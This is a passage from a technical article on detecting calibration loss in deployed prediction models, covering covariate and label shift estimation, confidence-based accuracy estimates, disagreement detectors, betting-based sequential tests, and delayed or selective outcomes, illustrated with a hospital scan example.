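Pampari and Ermon derive this by writing each joint density as the density of the input times the probability of the outcome given the input. Covariate shift leaves the second factor unchanged, so it cancels in the ratio.

The densities of images are unknown, but the hospital can estimate the weights with a classifier:

1. Mix equal numbers of reference scans and new scans, and train a classifier to tell them apart.
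2. For each reference scan, take the classifier's probability d that the scan is new, and set the weight to d/(1 − d).
3. In each band of reported probability, compute the weighted frequency of disease, Σwy/Σw, and compare it with the reported probability.

In the clinic's mixture, 68 of every 118 scans with the shadow are new, so d is 0.576 and the weight is 1.36. Scans without the shadow get a weight of 0.64. If the offline study had 500 patients with the shadow and 400 of them were sick, their weighted frequency of sickness is (1.36 × 400)/(1.36 × 500), or 80%. The frequency for the other patients stays at 20%, so the estimated ECE is zero.

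That is correct for covariate shift. If the blood test caused the change, the true ECE is 0.19, and the method will still estimate zero however many patients the hospital adds. If each reported probability matches the true risk in the reference data, weighting by inputs always gives an estimate of zero, because covariate shift can't make such a model miscalibrated.

Even when the assumption is true, the method is unreliable if few or no reference scans resemble the new ones, as with the old machine in the previous section. Pampari and Ermon cite a bound on the variance of the estimate that grows with the difference between the two distributions. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) studies how to estimate weights that have no upper limit. The classifier's probabilities also have to be accurate, since an error in d causes an error in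 the weight.

To reduce these problems, Pampari and Ermon estimate the weights from an internal layer of a network trained to make the two sets of inputs look alike. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) also trains a classifier to estimate the weights and uses them in an upper bound on calibration error in the new data.

Using such a summary of the scan adds the assumption that the chance of disease given the summary stays the same. In the earlier example with two machines, the frequency of disease among patients given a probability of 80% fell to 71% when the old machine took more of the scans. If the summary were only the reported probability, all these patients would get the same weight, and the estimate would stay at 80%.

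### Estimating how common the disease has become

Under label shift, the unknown is the new frequency of each outcome. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, turn an estimate of those frequencies into an estimate of calibration error. For the clinic, the steps are as follows:

1. From the offline study, take the share of diseased patients whom the model flags (80%) and the share of healthy patients whom it flags (20%).
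2. Count how many new patients the model flags (68%), and solve for the new disease rate: (0.68 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.80.
3. Divide the new rate of each outcome by the old one to get its weight. A diseased reference patient counts as 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 patients and a healthy one as 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.
4. In each band, multiply the share of reference patients who are in the band and diseased by 1.6, then divide by the share of new patients in the band. This gives 1.6 × 0.40/0.68 = 94% for the upper band and 1.6 × 0.10/0.32 = 50% for the lower.
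5. Average the gaps between these frequencies and the reported probabilities: 0.68 × 0.14 + 0.32 × 0.30 ≈ 0.19.

If the shift is really covariate shift, the model is still calibrated, and the estimate of 0.19 is a false alarm. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the ratios in the third step are also used to adjust a model's probabilities.

The estimate is also more sensitive to errors in the share of flagged patients when the model separates diseased from healthy patients poorly. In the clinic, an error of one percentage point in that share changes the estimated disease rate by 1/0.6, or 1.7 points. With a weak model that flags 55% of diseased patients and 45% of healthy ones, the same error changes the rate by 10 points.

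Unlike covariate shift, label shift can sometimes be ruled out without outcomes. If 90% of new scans showed the shadow, the second step would give a disease rate of 117%, which is impossible. More bands give more chances to find a contradiction, because a single disease rate has to be consistent with the share of patients in every band. Suppose 30% of diseased patients and 30% of healthy ones fall in a middle band. Label shift would keep that band at 30% of all patients, so a rise to 45% would mean something else had changed. Passing this check does not establish label shift, because covariate shift can produce any set of shares.

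Popordanoska and colleagues tested the method on standard collections of photographs, with networks from 20 to 152 layers deep. They trained networks on data in which the most common class was up to 100 times as frequent as the rarest and applied them to balanced data, and also did the reverse. They report reliable estimates throughout. The estimates improved when they used the true class frequencies, so part of the error came from estimating those frequencies. They produced the shifts by changing the number of photographs per class, which guaranteed the label shift that the method assumes, so the experiments did not test how it performs when that assumption fails.

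Some methods allow more than one thing to change at once. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) considers a joint shift in the outcomes and a few features, and proves conditions under which the data determine the answer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with populations that change while data quality problems arise. These methods replace a simple assumption with a weaker one, but the result of Garg and colleagues implies that they still need some assumption.

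### Average confidence as an estimate of accuracy

A monitor can also use the model's own confidence to estimate how often it is right. If the average confidence over a week is 87%, the estimated accuracy is 87%. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this estimate is unbiased if the model is calibrated on the new data. Averaging both sides of the definition of calibration, E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), gives

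E[Y] = E[f(X)].

For the model's top choice, the left side is its accuracy and the right side is its average confidence.

When the model is not calibrated, the estimate can be wrong by as much as the ECE, and by exactly that much if the gaps all go in the same direction. The method therefore can't reveal on its own that calibration has been lost. Suppose the clinic's pathologists narrow their definition of the disease, so that only 60% of patients with the shadow now have it, and nothing changes for the others. With half the patients in each group, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but the estimate stays at 80% because the scans and probabilities haven't changed.

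A fall in average confidence can still be a warning that harder cases are arriving. Kivimäki and colleagues tested this in batches of 500 predictions, as a monitor would receive them. They generated artificial data with two features and a yes-or-no outcome, trained seven kinds of classifier, and recalibrated each with isotonic regression. Then they raised the share of hard cases from 20% to 60% without changing the chance of the outcome for any input, which made this a pure covariate shift.

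When the best boundary between the two outcomes was a straight line, the estimates were off by an average of 1.3 percentage points. When the outcome depended on distance from a circle, the results varied greatly between classifiers. Each cell below gives the value before the shift, then the value when the shift was strongest.

| Recalibrated classifier | True accuracy | Calibration error | Average error of the estimate |
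|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 92.0%, 87.0% | 0.4%, 0.8% | 0.9, 1.0 points |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 90.6%, 84.4% | 1.1%, 4.1% | 0.9, 1.5 points |
| Naive Bayes | 80.1%, 51.8% | 0.4%, 16.2% | 1.2, 15.4 points |
| Logistic regression | 80.1%, 51.8% | 0.1%, 27.2% | 1.4, 26.8 points |

Logistic regression had the lowest calibration error of the four classifiers before the shift and the highest after it. It can only draw a straight boundary, which can't follow a circle, so its probabilities were right on average for the original mix of cases but not for the hard cases. Its accuracy fell to little better than chance, and average confidence reflected almost none of the drop. Across all classifiers and strengths of shift, the error in estimating accuracy from average confidence correlated with calibration error at 0.98 to 0.99.

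Kivimäki and colleagues also give confidence intervals for the estimate. For 500 predictions, each with 80% confidence, a 95% interval extends about 3.5 percentage points either way. The interval accounts for chance but not for miscalibration, so it would not have helped with logistic regression. They recommend relying on these estimators only where concept shift is not expected. When they looked for test data, they found that every dataset in a recent benchmark of shifts in tabular data contained concept shift, so they used artificial data. This suggests that their recommendation rules out many applications.

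Garg and colleagues propose a variant, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), that doesn't treat confidence as the probability of being correct. If the model is wrong on 10% of reference cases, ATC finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below, say 62%. If 25% of new cases fall below 62%, the estimated accuracy is 75%. On a range of image and language datasets, ATC estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods. However, it assumes that the same threshold still works after the shift. In simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues with calibrated confidence, ATC underestimated accuracy more and more as the shift grew, while average confidence remained a good estimate.

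Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate each class separately and combine several confidence scores. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, their tool reduced the error of existing estimates by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for marking regions in images. Most of the shifts came from differences in how the images were acquired. The calibration uses only labelled data from before the shift, so it would also miss a change of definition.

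### What happened on chest X-rays

Overall accuracy can be a poor guide in medicine. If only 5% of patients have a disease, a model that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate. Doctors usually want to know the share of diseased patients the model finds, or the share of flagged patients who are sick (the positive predictive value). Average confidence can also be used to estimate these. The average probability of disease among flagged patients estimates the positive predictive value. The same average among unflagged patients estimates how many sick patients the model missed, which makes it possible to estimate the share it finds.

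Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues tried this on three large public collections of chest X-rays in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (2025). On each collection, they trained a separate classifier for each of three conditions, including fluid around the lungs and a collapsed lung. They estimated each classifier's performance on held-out images from its own collection and on images from the other two, then compared the estimates with the performance calculated from the labels. They also extended ATC by setting separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

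| Estimate | Method | Same collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Average confidence | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Accuracy | ATC with separate thresholds | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Positive predictive value | Average confidence | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| Positive predictive value | ATC with separate thresholds | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Average confidence estimated accuracy reasonably well but was useless for estimating positive predictive value, even without a shift. Flühmann and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' poor calibration. ATC with separate thresholds did much better because it is fitted to the positive predictive value on reference data. But after a shift it was off by about 15 points on average, enough to mislead a doctor deciding which flagged patients to treat.

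They also created shifts artificially. They produced covariate shift by adding white bars to most of the images with disease and training a classifier that learned to rely on them. As they weakened the link between the bars and the disease in the test set, performance fell. The estimates also fell but remained too optimistic. They produced label shift by varying the share of patients with disease, originally 38%, from 5% to 95%. All the methods then had large errors, especially for quantities that depend on how common the disease is.

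Such errors occur with the clinic's model under label shift. Average confidence puts both the share of flagged patients who are sick and the share of unflagged patients who are healthy at 80%, but the true figures are 94% and 50%, respectively.

Shifts over time can produce a similar gap. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) followed a classifier trained on Telegram data, without retraining it, from January to May. Its average uncertainty (one minus its confidence) rose from 21.2% to 24.2%, while its error rate rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. In February the two were within a percentage point of each other, so checking only that month would have made the estimate look excellent. On Reddit data, uncertainty rose from 24.1% in 2019 to 26.8% in 2023, while the error rate rose from 15.3% to 34.5%. In both cases, the rise in uncertainty correctly indicated that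 errors had increased, but not by how much.

### Looking for disagreement between models

Another approach looks for inputs on which the reference data don't settle the answer. Several models may fit the old scans equally well and still disagree on the new ones, in which case some of them must be wrong there. Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turns this idea into an alarm:

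1. Train a network whose last layer gives a distribution over its internal scores instead of fixed scores. Random draws from this distribution act as alternative models.
2. Take a batch of held-out reference inputs and draw 5,000 sets of predictions. Record the largest share of the batch on which any set disagrees with the network's average prediction. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
3. Do the same for each batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if the largest disagreement is in the top 10% of the recorded values.

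The method needs no outcomes after training, and it doesn't need the training data during use, which helps when patient records have to stay private.

Its guarantee applies to an idealised version that searches through every model with a low error on the reference distribution. If the shift does not increase disagreement, the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen level, here 10%, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the amount of training data. If disagreement does increase enough, the version detects it with high probability. Apart from constant factors, the number of new inputs it needs is

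(d + ln(1/β)) / (ξ − 2ε)²,

where d measures the variety of models in the search, β is the accepted chance of missing the shift, ε is the deployed model's error on the reference distribution, and ξ is the largest increase in disagreement. With ε = 5%, an increase of 20 points takes four times as many inputs to detect as an increase of 30 points. If the alternative models already disagree at least as much on the old inputs as on the new ones, the alarm is hardly more likely than a false alarm, however many inputs arrive.

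The proof also assumes that each input has only one correct answer, which never changes. This excludes both concept shift and the clinic, where patients with the same shadow can be sick or healthy. More fundamentally, D3M tests for a loss of accuracy, not calibration. The label shift at the clinic leaves accuracy at 80%, so it is harmless by this standard, even though the ECE rises to 0.19.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the practical version on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. This is how often it raised an alarm:

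| Inputs per batch | Heart patients at other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Tissue slides from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 200 inputs, detection was almost certain. With 50 or fewer, results on the heart patients differed widely between training runs. An earlier method, Detectron, had higher detection rates in six of the nine comparisons with small batches, but it needs the training data and must retrain models during use.

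These detection rates are probably better than a new user would get. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly because they gave high detection rates on these shifts, and a hospital would not have data from a shift in advance. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on held-out reference data, and discarded the other runs. A hospital could apply the same false-alarm limit, because checking it requires no outcomes.

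The most realistic test of false alarms used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with a model that predicted death within 14 days. The model's performance hardly changed between half-years from 2018 on, and D3M, set to a 5% level, raised few alarms compared with other methods. Even if the false alarm rate were exactly 5%, weekly tests would give two or three false alarms a year. When the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85, performance fell, and D3M and the other methods detected it.

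Stable performance on those records doesn't necessarily mean stable calibration. Deaths fell from 3.99% of patients in the training period to 2.95% in the second half of 2021. If label shift caused the drop, a correct 50% probability of death should have fallen to about 42%. A monitor that raises no alarm for changes that don't affect accuracy could miss this one.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, applies the idea to large pretrained models for tabular data, which are hard to retrain. The method briefly adjusts the last part of such a model, trying to change its predictions on the new batch while keeping it correct on a small labelled reference set. If both are easy to achieve, the new batch probably differs from the reference data. With settings fixed in advance and K reference batches, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level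 plus 1/(K + 1), so 99 batches add at most one percentage point. The theorem about detection covers only extreme shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where the researchers checked it. The evidence that the method detects ordinary shifts is therefore experimental. In the main experiments, the researchers chose a learning rate using data with known shifts, so the false-alarm guarantee does not cover those results.

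## What can a monitor establish once outcomes arrive?

Once biopsy results arrive, a monitor can detect a loss of calibration under any kind of shift, even a new definition of the disease. However, it tests the model again whenever results come in, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. An offline study avoids this problem by testing the model once, on a number of outcomes that the hospital fixes in advance.

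Suppose the hospital tests each day's results with a test that wrongly rejects a calibrated model 5% of the time. The chance of a year without a false alarm is 0.95^365, about 1 in 135 million, and the first false alarm comes after 20 days on average. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls this a trap for anyone who monitors a deployed model. If the hospital instead runs each day's test on all the results to date, successive tests share most of their data, so false alarms build up more slowly, but one is still certain to come eventually.

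### Betting against the model

A different kind of test stays valid however often the hospital checks the result. The hospital keeps a running score, starting at 1, for only the outputs to which the model gives 90% confidence. It multiplies the score by 8/9 for each right output and by 2 for each wrong one, and raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20. Five wrong outputs in a row would trigger the alarm by raising the score from 1 to 32. Nine right outputs and one wrong one, the proportion expected at 90% confidence, would lower the score from 1 to about 0.69.

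The two factors compare the claimed accuracy of 90% with a suspected accuracy of 80%. Each factor is the probability of the result if the accuracy is 80%, divided by its probability if the accuracy is 90%. This gives 0.8/0.9 for a right output and 0.2/0.1 for a wrong one. Statisticians describe the score as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the model.

If the model is calibrated, the gambler can't expect to gain. The expected factor for the next output is

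0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

The expected score after the next output therefore equals the current score, whatever has happened so far. Since the score starts at 1, its expected value stays at 1 for as long as the monitor runs. This holds even if the gambler changes the bet along the way, provided each bet is fixed before its outcome is known. A running score is called an *e-process* if it can't become negative and its expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops.

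*Ville's inequality*, from 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms. For a score M that starts at 1, never becomes negative and never increases in expectation,

Pr( M reaches 1/α at any time ) ≤ α.

With α = 5%, the threshold is 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. Quitting can't raise the expected wealth above 1. But if the chance of ever reaching 20 were more than 5%, those cases alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expected wealth, which is impossible.

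The time to a correct alarm depends on how fast the score grows. If the true accuracy is 80%, the logarithm of the score rises on average by

0.8 × ln(8/9) + 0.2 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0444

per output. It has to reach ln 20, about 3.0, which takes about 68 outcomes. A smaller error takes far longer to detect and needs a gentler bet. For a suspected accuracy of 88%, the factors are 0.978 for a right output and 1.2 for a wrong one.

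| True accuracy | Outcomes needed with the bet for 80% | Outcomes needed with the bet for 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 68 | about 162 |
| 88% | the score tends to shrink | about 1,425 |

With ten such outputs a week, 68 outcomes take seven weeks to collect and 1,425 take more than two and a half years. The hospital can use both bets instead of guessing the right one in advance, because the average of several e-processes is also an e-process. With half a unit on each bet, it would need about 83 outcomes at a true accuracy of 80% and at most about 1,755 at 88%. It would need a third bet to detect an underconfident model that is right 97% of the time.

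A long calibrated period also delays the alarm after a shift. If the model is right 90% of the time for 1,000 outputs, the score from the bet for 80% typically falls to about 10⁻¹⁶. If the accuracy then drops to 80%, the score has to recover first, and the alarm takes about 894 outcomes instead of 68. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) likewise find in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* that the delay grows with the time before the shift.

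The usual remedy is to start a new bet at every output and add up all the scores. The expected total then grows by 1 with each output, so the 5% limit no longer holds. Instead, the average number of outputs before a false alarm is at least as large as the threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, a drop to 80% triggers an alarm about 156 outcomes later, however late the drop occurs. For a model that stays in use for years, a known rate of false alarms is probably more useful than a 5% limit that makes late shifts hard to detect.

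### Is the model miscalibrated, or has it changed?

The bets so far test one stated probability. For a numerical outcome, such as a fall in blood pressure, the model forecasts a whole distribution, and a monitor can use the *probability integral transform* (PIT). This is the forecast's cumulative distribution function evaluated at the outcome:

U = F(Y).

If the forecast gives an 80% chance of a fall of at most 12 mmHg and the fall is exactly 12, the PIT is 0.8. For calibrated forecasts, a tenth of outcomes land in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on, so the PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forecasts are too narrow if the PITs cluster at both ends, too wide if they cluster in the middle, and biased if they are skewed to one side.

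Computing the probability integral transform (PIT) for a yes-or-no outcome requires a random draw. For a patient given a 30% chance of disease, the PIT is a random number between 0 and 0.7 if the patient is healthy and between 0.7 and 1 if the patient is sick. If 40% of such patients are sick, 40% of the PITs fall in the top 30% of the range.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a test that bets against an even spread of PITs. Before each outcome, the test estimates the density of the PITs from the earlier ones. After the outcome, it multiplies the score by that density at the new PIT. For example, if 70% of earlier PITs fell in the upper half, the estimated density is 1.4 there and 0.6 in the lower half. If the forecast is calibrated, the next PIT is equally likely to fall in either half, so the expected factor is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 =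 1. The type of miscalibration doesn't have to be specified in advance, because the bet adapts to whatever has already appeared.

They applied it to forecasts for 22 German weather stations from 2009 to 2014. For next-day wind gusts at Schwerin, the score was above 10 million at the end of 2011. A calibrated forecast has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of ever reaching that level, so calibration is still rejected even though the final score was close to zero and the PITs over the whole period looked evenly spread. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias reversed direction at the end of 2011, and the bets then lost because they relied on the old direction. A falling score is therefore not evidence that calibration has recovered.

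Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, found a similar effect in economics. For one model's one-month forecasts of euro-area inflation, a standard test on the full sample found no sign of a problem (p = 0.815). The running score stayed near 1 for most of the period, then began rising in late 2022 and reached around 10 million, because the forecasts had been too narrow during the surge in inflation.

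Farran's PITMonitor answers a different question, which is whether the distribution of PITs has changed. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the PIT for each new outcome.
2. Rank it among all the PITs so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, whether or not the model is calibrated.
3. Bet on the next rank, using a histogram of the earlier ones.
4. Combine bets that start at every possible time, giving the bet that starts at output t a weight of 1/(t(t + 1)). The weights add up to 1, so the 5% limit on false alarms holds at a threshold of 20.

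A model whose predictions have always been ten points too high passes this test. If it suddenly becomes calibrated, PITMonitor may raise an alarm, and someone has to compare the PITs from before and after the change to see that it was an improvement. PITMonitor also compares the stream only with its own past. A model that moves from a specialist clinic to a screening programme may be badly miscalibrated from the first day, and PITMonitor would have no change to detect unless the hospital first fed in the outcomes from the offline study.

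Farran tested it on artificial data with a neural network that was well calibrated at the start. Each of the 10,000 streams had 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. The table compares the method with ADWIN, a detector from 2007 that monitors a general signal over a window of recent cases and adapts the window's length.

| Detector | False alarms before the change | Mean delay, abrupt change | Mean delay, gradual change | Mean delay, change that spreads from part of the inputs |
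|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 cases | 189 cases | 1,919 cases |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 cases | 27 cases | 115 cases |

PITMonitor and ADWIN both detected the change in every stream where they had not already given a false alarm. ADWIN did better on every measure, but it has no guarantee for an unlimited stream, and its 0.9% false alarm rate applies only to 2,500 cases of this kind. Four of the other six detectors, run with their default settings, gave false alarms in more than 90% of the streams, so a detector without a guarantee can be very unreliable. The benchmark probably understates PITMonitor's main advantage, because changes of this sort make predictions less accurate as well as less calibrated. A test in which only calibration changed would have been more informative.

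PITMonitor also has trouble detecting changes after a long stable period. A bet that starts at output 2,500 has such a small weight that it must reach about 125 million to trigger the alarm on its own. Meanwhile, the new PITs join the old ones in the ranking, so the change gradually stops looking unusual.

### Monitoring losses

Instead of testing probabilities, a monitor can test whether a model's average loss has passed a limit. The loss might be 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, or the squared error used in the Brier score. Timans and colleagues multiply the running score at each output by

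1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is the loss, between 0 and 1, ε is the highest acceptable expected loss, and λ is the size of the bet. The earlier bet is a special case. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 10/9, the factor is 8/9 for a right output and 2 for a wrong one. The guarantee makes no assumption about the kind of shift. It limits false alarms as long as the expected loss stays at or below ε at every step, even if the data change in other ways.

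One experiment mixed more and more unfamiliar images into the input of an image classifier. Another monitored a classifier of satellite photographs over the five years after its training data ended. Tracking the plain average of past losses raised alarms early, but too many were false. The betting scores kept false alarms within the limit but took longer to detect real problems.

A monitor that tracks a model's loss can miss a decline in calibration. In the clinic example from the previous section, the label shift raised the ECE but left accuracy unchanged. The Brier score also stayed at 0.16, because the model still gave 80% to its chosen answer and was still right 80% of the time, so a monitor of either measure would not react. Among patients given a 20% chance of disease, half are now sick. A betting test on that group would need only about 14 outcomes to detect the change if the bet assumed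 the correct new rate.

A rise in average loss can also be a false alarm. If harder cases arrive and the model correctly gives them lower confidence, the average loss rises even though the model is still calibrated.

Loss monitors can work with only a few true outcomes. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to predict the missing outcomes, then use the known ones to correct the resulting estimate. Suppose the predictions imply an error rate of 12% on 1,500 outputs without known outcomes. On 100 outputs with known outcomes, they imply 13%, but the true rate is 16%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (16% − 13%) = 15%.

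This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, because the correction removes its bias. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, so the alarm comes sooner. But the known outcomes must come from a random sample of the same outputs, or the correction will be wrong.

In their experiments, each time step brought one true outcome and 15 guessed ones. When an image classifier's risk passed the limit at step 600, the method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the true outcomes. A monitor with no true outcomes never raised an alarm. When the risk of a language model that answered questions passed the limit at step 280, the method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true outcomes did so at about step 530. Adding guessed outcomes shortened the delays, but most of each delay remained.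 The false-alarm limit in these tests was 25%, and a stricter limit would mean longer delays.

Part of the delay occurs because the method tests the average loss since the start. If a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 outputs and then rises to 20%, the running average passes 15% only after another 1,000 outputs.

Operators also replace the models they monitor. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, study a question-answering service that gives a set of possible answers, with a certified upper limit on how often the set misses the right one. If each new version gets its own certificate with a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one of 100 certificates is wrong is 99.4%. Dubey and Huo instead split one allowed chance of error among all the versions and keep one running score that never restarts. Each version also needs fresh labelled data for calibration. When a weaker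 model replaced a stronger one, the miss rate was 9.9% with fresh calibration, under the 10% target, but 16.4% with the old model's calibration.

### How many loans, or which ones?

An alarm is more useful if it shows what to repair. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates two kinds of miscalibration in models that predict whether homeowners will pay off a mortgage early. The first occurs when interest rates fall and many more people refinance, which makes the predicted probabilities too low for all loans. The remedy is a simple adjustment to their overall level. The second, a weaker link between the predictions and what borrowers do, is more serious.

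Xu writes the true log-odds of early repayment as

α + βθ,

where θ is the log-odds that the model predicts. The intercept α moves all the odds up or down together, and the *calibration slope* β shows how well differences between predictions match real differences. A calibrated model has α = 0 and β = 1. With a slope below 1, the predictions are too spread out.

To test the slope, the monitor takes the number of loans repaid in a month as given and looks only at which loans they were. For example, if two loans have predicted repayment chances of 10% and 1%, the odds of the first are 11 times those of the second. If exactly one is repaid, the probability that it is the first is 11/12, or 92%, when the slope is 1, and 77% when the slope is 0.5. A refinancing wave that multiplies both loans' odds by five changes neither probability, because the common factor cancels.

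Xu applied this to loans from Freddie Mac, the US mortgage company, using 20,000 loans a month. The test period ran from 2016 to 2025. A monitor of the level raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model that Xu retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. A second monitor, for whether the slope had fallen below a tolerated minimum, never raised an alarm. A third, for any change in the slope, signalled a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018. The two slope results are consistent because a slope can fall and still be above the minimum.

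Making the slope monitor insensitive to level also makes it slower. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, it took a median of 45 months to raise an alarm. A simpler detector took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the level had changed substantially.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Most of these methods assume that each outcome arrives before the next bet. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives typical waits of several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions.

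If the wait for outcomes is always the same and patients' outcomes are independent, the monitor detects a change later by the length of that wait. In the earlier example of a drop to 80% accuracy, a six-week wait for biopsies would lengthen the detection delay from seven weeks to 13.

Overlapping forecasts are harder to handle because one shock can affect many of them. If an economist forecasts inflation 12 months ahead every month, a shock can throw off a dozen forecasts before the first outcome is known, and multiplying their factors would count that shock many times. Arnold and colleagues instead split the forecasts into 12 series, each with forecasts made 12 months apart, and average the highest scores the series have reached. They also multiply the threshold by e × ln 12, which raises it from 20 to about 135. Each series has only a twelfth of the data, and Grob and colleagues found that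 evidence against several inflation models faded at longer horizons, although large failures, such as those after the pandemic, still showed up.

The wait can also depend on the outcome. Suppose laboratories report positive biopsies after two weeks and negative ones after six. A monitor that uses results as they arrive will receive only positive ones from week two to week six and raise a false alarm. Processing patients in the order of their scans avoids this, but then no result can be used until those of all earlier patients have arrived. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a related problem in experiments, where a treatment can change which outcomes have arrived by a given date.

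### Outcomes seen only for selected cases

Many outcomes never arrive. Doctors don't biopsy everyone, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of judges, who learn whether defendants reoffend before trial only if they release them. Such data have *selective labels*.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease and 30 of them have it, so the model is calibrated. Doctors biopsy only the 40 who seem most ill and find disease in 20. The observed frequency is 50%, so the model's predictions look 20 points too low. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that unobserved outcomes can in this way look like a change in the chance of the outcome given the input. An e-process computed from these biopsies would raise a false alarm, and more biopsies chosen the same way would strengthen the apparent evidence of miscalibration.

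If doctors choose patients for biopsy using only the model's probability, the observed frequency within each probability band remains correct. But if they biopsy nobody below 10%, the monitor has no evidence about that band. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats selection based on the model's prediction as a separate problem from delay, because the bias comes from how cases are selected rather than when their outcomes arrive.

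Without further assumptions, the data only narrow the true frequency to a range. In the example, the 60 patients without a biopsy might all be healthy or all be sick, so the frequency among the 100 could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the worst losses in a population, and ranks further outcomes to collect by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost.

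A random sample of the unselected cases solves the problem more directly. If the hospital biopsies one in five of the other 60 patients, it will find about 2 sick patients among those 12. Each sampled patient represents five unselected patients, so the estimate is 20 + 2 × 5 = 30 sick patients out of 100, which is correct. Whether the extra biopsies are justified depends on medical as well as statistical considerations.

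### Predictions that change the outcome

A useful prediction often leads someone to prevent the predicted event. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of septic shock without extra treatment. Doctors give antibiotics to half of them, chosen at random, which halves those patients' risk to 20%. Ten treated and 20 untreated patients then develop shock. The observed rate is 30%, and the model looks ten percentage points too high because the doctors acted on its prediction.

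In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) ask when a hospital can monitor only the untreated patients. The overall error rate among untreated patients is misleading because most of them had a low predicted risk. Calibration within a band of predicted risk can still be correct, as in this example, where 20 of the 50 untreated patients develop shock. This requires that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat doesn't depend on anything else related to the outcome, or that the monitor accounts for those other factors.

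But doctors usually know more than the model. If they treat the 50 patients who look worst, perhaps only 15 of the other 50 (30%) will develop shock, and a test of calibration will wrongly reject the model. A test of change can still work if the doctors' selection always lowers the observed frequency by the same ten points, because a later rise from 30% to 40% among untreated patients then reflects a real rise of ten points in the whole band. Feng and colleagues prove that monitoring remains valid under this weaker condition.

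The condition fails if doctors change how they select patients, which is likely as they learn how much to trust a model. Detection is also slower when doctors trust the model strongly, because they leave few high-risk patients untreated. If they treat everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, there are no untreated patients against whom to check those predictions.

Some treatment decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies this problem in predictions of neurological recovery. For the uncertain cases, it compares predictions with experts' guesses of what would have happened, which are imperfect but better than leaving those patients out. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj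 and Liu (2020) find that without data on the effects of the intervention, an evaluation of a model's benefit to patients needs strong assumptions, gives only a best-case bound, or measures nothing meaningful.

Feng and colleagues also tried their monitor on records of patients at risk of nausea after surgery. It raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a risk calculator that was not updated. A continually retrained version adapted to the changes and remained well calibrated.

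## Can a model be recalibrated as it runs, and would that replace checking?

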